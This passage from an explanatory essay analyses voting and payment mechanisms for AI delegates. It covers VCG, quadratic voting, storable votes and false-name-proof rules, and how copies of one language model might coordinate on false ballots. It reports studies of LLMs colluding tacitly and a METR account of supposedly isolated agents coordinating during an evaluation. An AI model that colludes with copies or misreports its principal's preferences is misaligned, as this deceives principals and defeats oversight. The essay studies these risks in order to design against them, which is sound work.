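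Without payments, a group that likes some answers more than others but gives even its least favourite a positive score can always gain by reporting a lower score for that answer, whatever the other groups report. Sun and colleagues add a VCG-type payment that also counts the penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove that reporting both scores and group size truthfully is then a dominant strategy, that no truthful group ends up with negative utility, and that the provider never has to pay a group.

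To calculate what a group owes, the provider has to know which model it would have trained without that group. With ten groups, this means training ten more models. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. One uses versions of the main model saved during training, which takes little extra computation but gives up the guarantee of truthfulness. The other stops the extra training runs early. This preserves truthfulness, but the provider may then have to pay some groups.

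Errors in the scores weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the provider measures every score to within *ε*, a group of *w* members can gain at most 2*wε* by lying about its scores. With an error of 0.01, a group of seven can gain at most 0.14, while the most it could get from a model is 7. This bound assumes that training finds the best model for the scores it receives. Real fine-tuning may not, and truthful reporting can then fail for the reason that Soumalias and colleagues give.

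Sun and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by choosing from a fixed set of models, which they made by blending versions of Llama 2 trained for different goals. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Each could exaggerate its size or subtract part of the other group's scores from its own. Both lies produced a model that the lying group liked better, but the higher payment always outweighed the gain. The theorem already guarantees this result for a fixed set of models, so the experiments mainly show how much a group could gain by lying if there were no payments.

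More recent papers keep the payments but use them to allocate different things. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains the language model to turn bids into a reply. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) holds a separate auction for each segment of a reply and counts the value of ordinary content, so an advertisement appears only if it increases the total value. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies VCG payments outside advertising, to a planner that needs honest information about participants' costs.

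### Lying together

All these guarantees are about one delegate lying alone. Suppose three delegates value Y at 10 each and two value X at 5 each:

| Reports for X | Total for X | Total for Y | Winner | Payments by the two X-supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 (true) | 10 | 30 | Y | 0 and 0 |
| 40 and 5 | 45 | 30 | X | 25 and 0 |
| 40 and 40 | 80 | 30 | X | 0 and 0 |

A delegate that lies alone pays 25 for an outcome worth 5 to it. But if both delegates report 40, neither pays anything, because X would still beat Y by 40 to 30 if either one were removed. The group then gets a true total value of 10 from X instead of 30 from Y.

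Neither party has a reason to break this agreement, unlike the compromise between two blocs in the moral parliament, because each already gets X for free and can't do better by changing its report. A single principal could get the same result by registering two delegates.

The lie is risky if the two misjudge how much the others value Y. If Y were worth 60 to its supporters, X would still win by 80 to 60, but each liar would pay 60 − 40 = 20. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, use a similar example and prove that redesigning the payments can't prevent such deals. If a scheme always picks the option with the highest total value and makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy for each individual, then for any group size above one, some group of that size can gain by lying together.

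They also show that the danger shrinks in large populations. If people's values follow a normal distribution, groups much smaller than the square root of the population can expect to gain almost nothing per member. A parliament with five delegates is too small for this protection. Green and Laffont add that liars have difficulty coordinating without communicating, because the best lie depends on how many others are lying. Coordination may be easier for copies of one model, as the next section discusses.

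### Whose money it is

A payment influences a delegate only if the delegate cares about it. Suppose a developer rewards delegate 1 from the opening example for how good the winner is for its principal, without subtracting the charge. The delegate then learns to report 0 for B, which elects A and costs the principal 5 credits. A delegate that spends its principal's money therefore has to value that money as much as she does. A delegate that values it more would make the opposite mistake and understate how much she cares about who wins.

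Even when truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, a model may not report truthfully. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested language models in a sealed-bid VCG auction for a single item and found that whether they bid truthfully depended on the model. A delegate in such an auction doesn't need to predict what others will bid, but it still has to recognise that bidding below its true value cannot help.

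Real money also gives wealthy principals more influence. Suppose ten residents would each pay 50 to keep a factory out of their neighbourhood, and its owner would pay 600 to build it. The factory wins by 600 to 500. The owner pays 500, but the residents do not receive it, because compensating them according to their reports would encourage them to exaggerate. If the residents were richer, they might pay more for the same clean air and win.

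Giving every delegate the same number of artificial credits would avoid this inequality. It would also suit delegates of moral theories, which have no money. But if delegates receive new credits before each decision and cannot save them, they have no reason to hold any back. If they can save credits, each credit has value because it can be used for influence later. That value depends on how many credits a delegate has left and which decisions are still to come, so VCG's assumption that each outcome has a fixed value in credits no longer holds. Designers have therefore developed other rules for spending credits.

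### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl proposed, a delegate can buy any number of votes for or against a proposal, and *v* votes cost *v*² credits. Two votes cost 4 credits and ten cost 100. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so a delegate that cares twice as much has reason to buy about twice as many, provided that every delegate expects an extra vote to have the same chance of changing the result.

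Suppose one delegate gains 10 from a proposal and nine others lose 1 each. If each delegate buys votes in proportion to its gain or loss, the proposal passes by ten votes to nine, which is right because the net gain is 1. Majority voting would reject it by nine to one.

Buying votes in proportion to the strength of one's preference is not a dominant strategy, because a delegate that knows it will lose however much it spends should buy no votes. Steven Lalley and Weyl proved that when voters pay with real money and draw their values independently from a known distribution, the welfare loss in equilibrium approaches zero as the number of voters grows. So votes reflect the strength of preferences only approximately, and only in equilibrium in large groups.

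When delegates have a fixed budget of credits for several proposals, predicting which votes will be close matters even more. Suppose a delegate has 100 credits and stakes of 3 and 4 in two proposals. If both votes seem equally likely to be close, it should buy 6 and 8 votes, which cost 36 + 64 = 100 credits. If the second vote is only half as likely to be close, it should buy about 8.3 and 5.5. The moral theories that Ecoffet and Lehman trained also learned to spend their vote budgets tactically. Budgets also equalise total influence, so a delegate with a lot at stake in every decision gets no more votes than one that hardly cares about any.

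Quadratic voting is even easier to exploit with extra delegates than VCG. Ten votes cost one delegate 100 credits, but ten delegates can buy one vote each for a total of 10 credits.

### Storable votes

Storable votes, which Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, are simpler. Each delegate gets one vote for each yes-or-no decision in a series and can save votes to cast several on a later decision.

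Storable votes can replace some vote trading. In the earlier example, three bills were each worth 5 to the delegate that proposed it and −2 to each of the others, and all three failed under majority voting. If each delegate instead has three storable votes and casts them all for its own bill, all three bills pass and every delegate gains. If ties count as defeats, no delegate can do better by changing its votes while the others keep theirs the same. Blocking another delegate's bill would take all three of its votes, so its own bill would fail.

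If the decisions don't affect one another, a delegate has no reason to vote for the side it likes less. But it still chooses strategically how many votes to cast, because the best number depends on how many the others will use and save. The number of votes therefore reflects strength of preference only in equilibrium, and only roughly, since delegates cannot split a vote.

### Linking many decisions

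Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein (2007) use a quota instead of a price. Suppose delegates face 100 similar decisions, and the designer knows that each delegate cares strongly about a decision half the time. Each delegate must claim to care strongly about exactly 50 of them. If it exaggerates how much it cares about one decision, it must understate how much it cares about another, so it does best to use its claims on the decisions it cares about most.

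The quota sometimes forces even an honest delegate to misreport. If it cares strongly about 54 decisions, it has to describe four of them as minor. When each decision has an independent 50% chance of mattering strongly, an honest delegate misreports about 4 decisions in 100 on average, but only about 40 in 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of linked decisions grows, some equilibria come arbitrarily close to the efficient outcome, with delegates telling the truth as often as their quotas allow. Truthfulness is therefore approximate, and it holds in equilibrium rather than as a dominant strategy.

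AI delegates could handle thousands of linked decisions, which few people would have time for. But the designer has to know in advance how often each delegate will care strongly, and the decisions have to be similar and independent. If a factory closes in a delegate's district and most of the year's decisions matter to its principal, a quota that lets it call only half of them important would force it to describe many that matter as minor.

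## Many delegates built on one model

Strategyproofness compares a delegate's sincere ballot with its other possible ballots while every other voter's ballot stays fixed. This comparison makes sense for people who decide separately but fits poorly when many delegates run on the same language model, because copies with similar instructions may all choose the same false ballot without communicating.

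Suppose 100 delegates vote by plurality, where 42 support A, 38 support B, and the other 20 rank C first, B second and A last. If all vote sincerely, A wins. None of the 20 can change this alone, since one more vote would only bring B to 39, so sincere voting is a Nash equilibrium. But if five of them switch to B, B wins by 43 to 42. If all 20 run on one model and that model leads them to switch, B wins by 58 to 42.

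The 20 delegates can act as a bloc because their principals want the same thing. Copies of the same model would have opposed aims if their principals did.

### Expecting the others to do the same

A delegate that knows it has 19 copies might reason that they will decide whatever it decides. Philosophers disagree about whether it should act on this reasoning. Evidential decision theory treats the delegate's choice as evidence about what the copies will do, while causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes.

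*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium based on the first view. A player considering a new strategy assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keep their current strategy. The players are in equilibrium if, under this assumption, none of them expects to gain by switching. With *b* = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and with *b* = 1 everyone uses whichever strategy is best when all share it.

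In the plurality example, with the other 80 ballots fixed, sincere voting is no longer an equilibrium if *b* is above 0. Switching to B can't hurt, and it has some chance of bringing along the four other votes B needs. With *b* = 0.5, that chance is 99.8%. The same reasoning can also support cooperation. For example, the two-bloc compromise in the moral parliament would hold if *b* were at least one in nine.

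Kundu and colleagues also had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it gave a similarity score, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at higher scores.

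The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs, so they seem to have cooperated because they expected to benefit. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random scores. An organiser might therefore change how delegates behave just by announcing that they are similar. But cooperation was much harder with more than two players, so the result is less informative about a bloc of 20.

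### Matching is easier than differing

Copies can also agree without reasoning about similarity at all. For *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city. One group simply had to give a valid answer. Another would get a reward for matching a randomly chosen partner, and a third for differing from one. Each model answered every question 50 times under each condition. The table shows how often two answers agreed:

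| Pair | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Telling models that they faced an identical copy changed their written reasoning but had little effect on the results. So copies may coordinate well even if nobody tells them they are copies.

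In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice coordination questions. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the lists. In an election where all delegates see the same list, this habit would lead them to agree. Showing each delegate the options in its own random order would remove that cue.

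Matching helps the C-supporters in the plurality example, but it can be disastrous under other rules. Slinko and White (2013), in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?*, give an example with four voters and the Borda count, with ties going to the earlier letter. Two voters rank A, B, C, one ranks B, C, A and one ranks C, B, A:

| Ballots of the two A-supporters | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
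| Both sincere | 4 | 5 | 3 | B |
| One reports A, C, B | 4 | 4 | 4 | A (tie-break) |
| Both report A, C, B | 4 | 3 | 5 | C |

Either A-supporter could get its favourite by misreporting if the other votes honestly. If both misreport, they elect their worst option, which Slinko and White call overshooting. Two copies that always give the same answer can't avoid this by having only one of them misreport.

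They could do so some of the time by choosing at random. Suppose they value A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0. If each independently misreports with probability one third, A and B each win four times in nine and C wins once in nine. The average value to them is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for sincere voting. If their seats were numbered, the copies could do even better by following a convention that the lower-numbered one misreports.

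Overshooting is a danger for only some strategic votes. Slinko and White call a strategic vote safe if, when everyone else votes sincerely, it cannot leave like-minded voters worse off than sincere voting would, however many of them cast it. The switch to B in the plurality example is safe. Slinko and White prove that every non-dictatorial rule under which at least three options can win has some profile where a single voter can gain by casting a safe false ballot.

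### How much of this comes from actual votes

Almost all the evidence on coordination comes from games other than elections. No published experiment seems to have tested whether delegates built on the same model converge on a false ballot that gets them a better outcome under a standard voting rule. The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues tests one model against fixed ballots, although an appendix describes an extension to coalitions. In the NomicLaw experiment, copies of one model voted alongside each other, but mostly for their own proposals instead of forming a bloc.

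Agents that can send messages may collude more openly, though neither of the following examples involved an election. In *Colosseum* (2026), the messages of language-model agents showed clearer signs of collusion when the agents were instructed to favour their own coalition. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, described how hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated during an evaluation.

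The claim that same-model delegates would vote as a bloc is therefore an inference. It is fairly strong when the same false ballot is an obvious choice for all of them, because copies of a model often give the same answer to the same question. It is weaker when the manipulation requires copies to cast different ballots.

### Which rules withstand groups

A voting rule is group-strategyproof if no set of voters can all gain by changing their ballots together. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that dictatorships are the only deterministic rules with this property when at least three options can win and voters may have any ranking. Other group-strategyproof rules need limits on the rankings voters may have, or only two options.

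However, if there are no payments, ordinary strategyproofness is enough to prevent copies whose principals want the same thing from gaining by casting false ballots together. Suppose several delegates with identical preferences have all cast false ballots, then switch to sincere ones one at a time. Under a strategyproof rule, no delegate loses by switching, and since the others in the group have the same preferences, they don't lose either. The group therefore does at least as well by voting sincerely.

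| Rule | Preferences assumed | Can a like-minded group gain? | Can a mixed group gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on two options | Any | No | No |
| Median, with or without phantoms | Single-peaked on a line | No | No |
| Random dictatorship | Any strict ranking | No | Yes |
| Majority vote on each bill | Separable | No | Yes |
| Independent markets rule for budgets | Total distance from an ideal | No | Yes |
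| VCG payments | Quasilinear | Yes | Yes |
| Plurality, Borda, instant runoff, Schulze, score voting | Any | Yes | Yes |

VCG payments are an exception because each delegate cares about its own payment, so two delegates that place the same values on the options can still gain by lowering each other's payments.

A mixed group can gain from a joint misreport without hurting anyone. In the earlier budget example, the independent markets rule gave two delegates 50, 25 and 25 hours, although both preferred 60, 20 and 20. They can get that division if both report it. Under random dictatorship, the two-bloc compromise also benefits both sides. A designer may therefore want to allow some joint misreports.

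### How large a group has to be

Under a manipulable rule, a group's power depends on how close the election is. If *n* voters choose between two options by tossing coins, the margin is typically around √*n*, so a group much smaller than √*n* seldom decides the result.

Xia and Conitzer extended this idea to nearly all common voting rules in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*. Their result covers rules under which each ballot adds points to a set of totals and only the order of the totals determines the winner. It assumes that the *n* voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution in which every ranking is possible. If the number of manipulators grows no faster than *n*^*p*, for some *p* below ½, the chance that they can manipulate a random election shrinks at least as fast as *n*^(*p* − ½). For a group of fixed size, quadrupling the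 number of voters roughly halves the upper bound on that chance. Groups much larger than √*n* can almost always elect any option they want, if every option keeps a real chance of winning as the number of voters grows.

Twenty same-model delegates among 100 fall between these cases, because √100 is 10 and the group is only twice that. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) prove that when a group's size is a fixed multiple of √*n*, its chance of changing the winner approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, and that this limit rises smoothly with the multiple. All these results are asymptotic, describing what happens as the number of voters grows without limit, so they give no figure for a body of 100.

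Under plurality with three options, 20 delegates that vote together can elect any option about 98% of the time if the other 80 choose at random. But if each of the 80 votes for A with a probability of 50%, B with 30% and C with 20%, the group can elect B only about two times in three and C about one time in four. These figures measure the power of 20 votes cast together, whether or not they are sincere.

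The same share of delegates built on one popular model matters more in a larger body. If a fifth of all principals use the model, it casts 20 votes in a body of 100, which is twice √*n*, and 2,000 votes in a body of 10,000, which is 20 times √*n*.

The √*n* results depend on voters being independent, which is doubtful for delegates that share a model. Slinko and White note that if all possible tallies of the ballots are equally likely, which makes voters' preferences correlated, the smallest group able to manipulate the outcome may on average be a fixed share of the voters. The √*n* results can therefore overstate what a small group can do.

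### When votes have different weights

A group also has to work out which ballots to cast. This is easy if its members have equal votes and there are few options, because a program only needs to find how many members should submit each ranking. With twenty members and three options, there are only 53,130 possibilities. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) proves that under the Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, there is a fast procedure for finding these ballots for groups of any size, even with many options.

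Unequal weights make the calculation harder. Suppose a group whose votes have a total weight of 30 wants A to beat B and C under Borda. All its members rank A first, which leaves 30 points for the candidates they rank second. If A wins only when neither B nor C gets more than 15 of these points, the members must split into two sets of equal weight, one ranking B second and the other ranking C second. With weights of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the members with weights 8 and 7 can form one set and the rest can form the other. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete in general.

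*Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* (Conitzer and Sandholm) shows that getting a chosen option elected with weighted votes is intractable under every rule it studies except a knockout with a fixed schedule. *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?* (Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang) shows that this hardness carries over to an individual manipulator who has incomplete information about the other votes.

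This computational hardness might matter for shareholder votes, where shareholders hold different numbers of shares, but a small group can search by brute force. In the Borda example, 20 members would have only about a million ways to divide into two sides. Communication may be the bigger obstacle, because identical copies would have to cast different ballots, and each would need to know which side it was on.

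### One principal with several delegates

If delegates are easy to create, a principal can enter several of them instead of relying on strangers who use the same model. A rule is false-name-proof if no voter benefits from casting more than one vote. Even a group-strategyproof rule can fail to be false-name-proof. In the earlier median example, the principal who wants 60 could raise the outcome from 30 to 60 by entering two more delegates that report 60.

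False-name-proof rules can hardly respond to votes. Suppose one principal wants A, another wants B, and a rule that treats the options alike gives each a 50% chance. Then a second A-supporter joins. If this raised A's chance, the first A-supporter could have gained by entering a second delegate. If it lowered A's chance, the newcomer would have done better to stay away. A rule that rewards neither extra votes nor abstention must therefore keep A's chance at 50%. The same argument applies to each further supporter, so A still has only a 50% chance when 99 principals want it and one wants B.

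Conitzer proves in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* that every such rule has the same form. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one that all voters prefer, or tosses a coin if they disagree. Among the 21 voters in the earlier example, the only unanimous preference was for B over D. Even if the fixed probability is zero, B would win 33% of the time, A and C 25% each, and D 17%.

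A rule that favours one option can remove the advantage of adding delegates. If a proposal needs unanimous support, extra supporters cannot outvote an opponent, and extra opponents make no difference because one can already block the proposal. However, this also lets any single principal keep the existing policy in place.

Most designers would do better to limit extra delegates than to make the voting rule immune to them. They could verify the principal behind each delegate, which would expose duplicates. However, someone might still borrow or buy another person's credentials, and principals would lose some anonymity.

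Verification does not by itself limit how many delegates a principal may enter, so it works best with one seat per principal. Someone who enters ten delegates would then have a single vote to divide among them. The moral parliament does something similar, since splitting a theory's delegation into smaller groups does not give it more seats. This limit does not prevent blocs that form when separate principals choose the same model. Limiting seats per model would, but people would then lose influence because of the software they chose.

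If nobody can verify principals, the organisers could charge for extra votes. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, point out that earlier negative results assumed extra votes were free. Suppose there are two options, each principal values getting the preferred one at no more than 1, and each extra vote costs 0.05. A rule can then start each option at a 50% chance and raise the leader's chance by five percentage points for each vote in its lead. Buying another vote is never profitable, but an option that leads by 55 votes to 45 is certain to win.

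This protection fails if one principal has much more at stake than the organisers assumed. It also fails if principals share costs, because ten people on the same side could each pay 0.005 for an extra vote worth up to 0.05 to each of them. A fee therefore suits open forums with low stakes, while a body that makes important decisions for people would be safer if it verified principals and gave each of them one seat.
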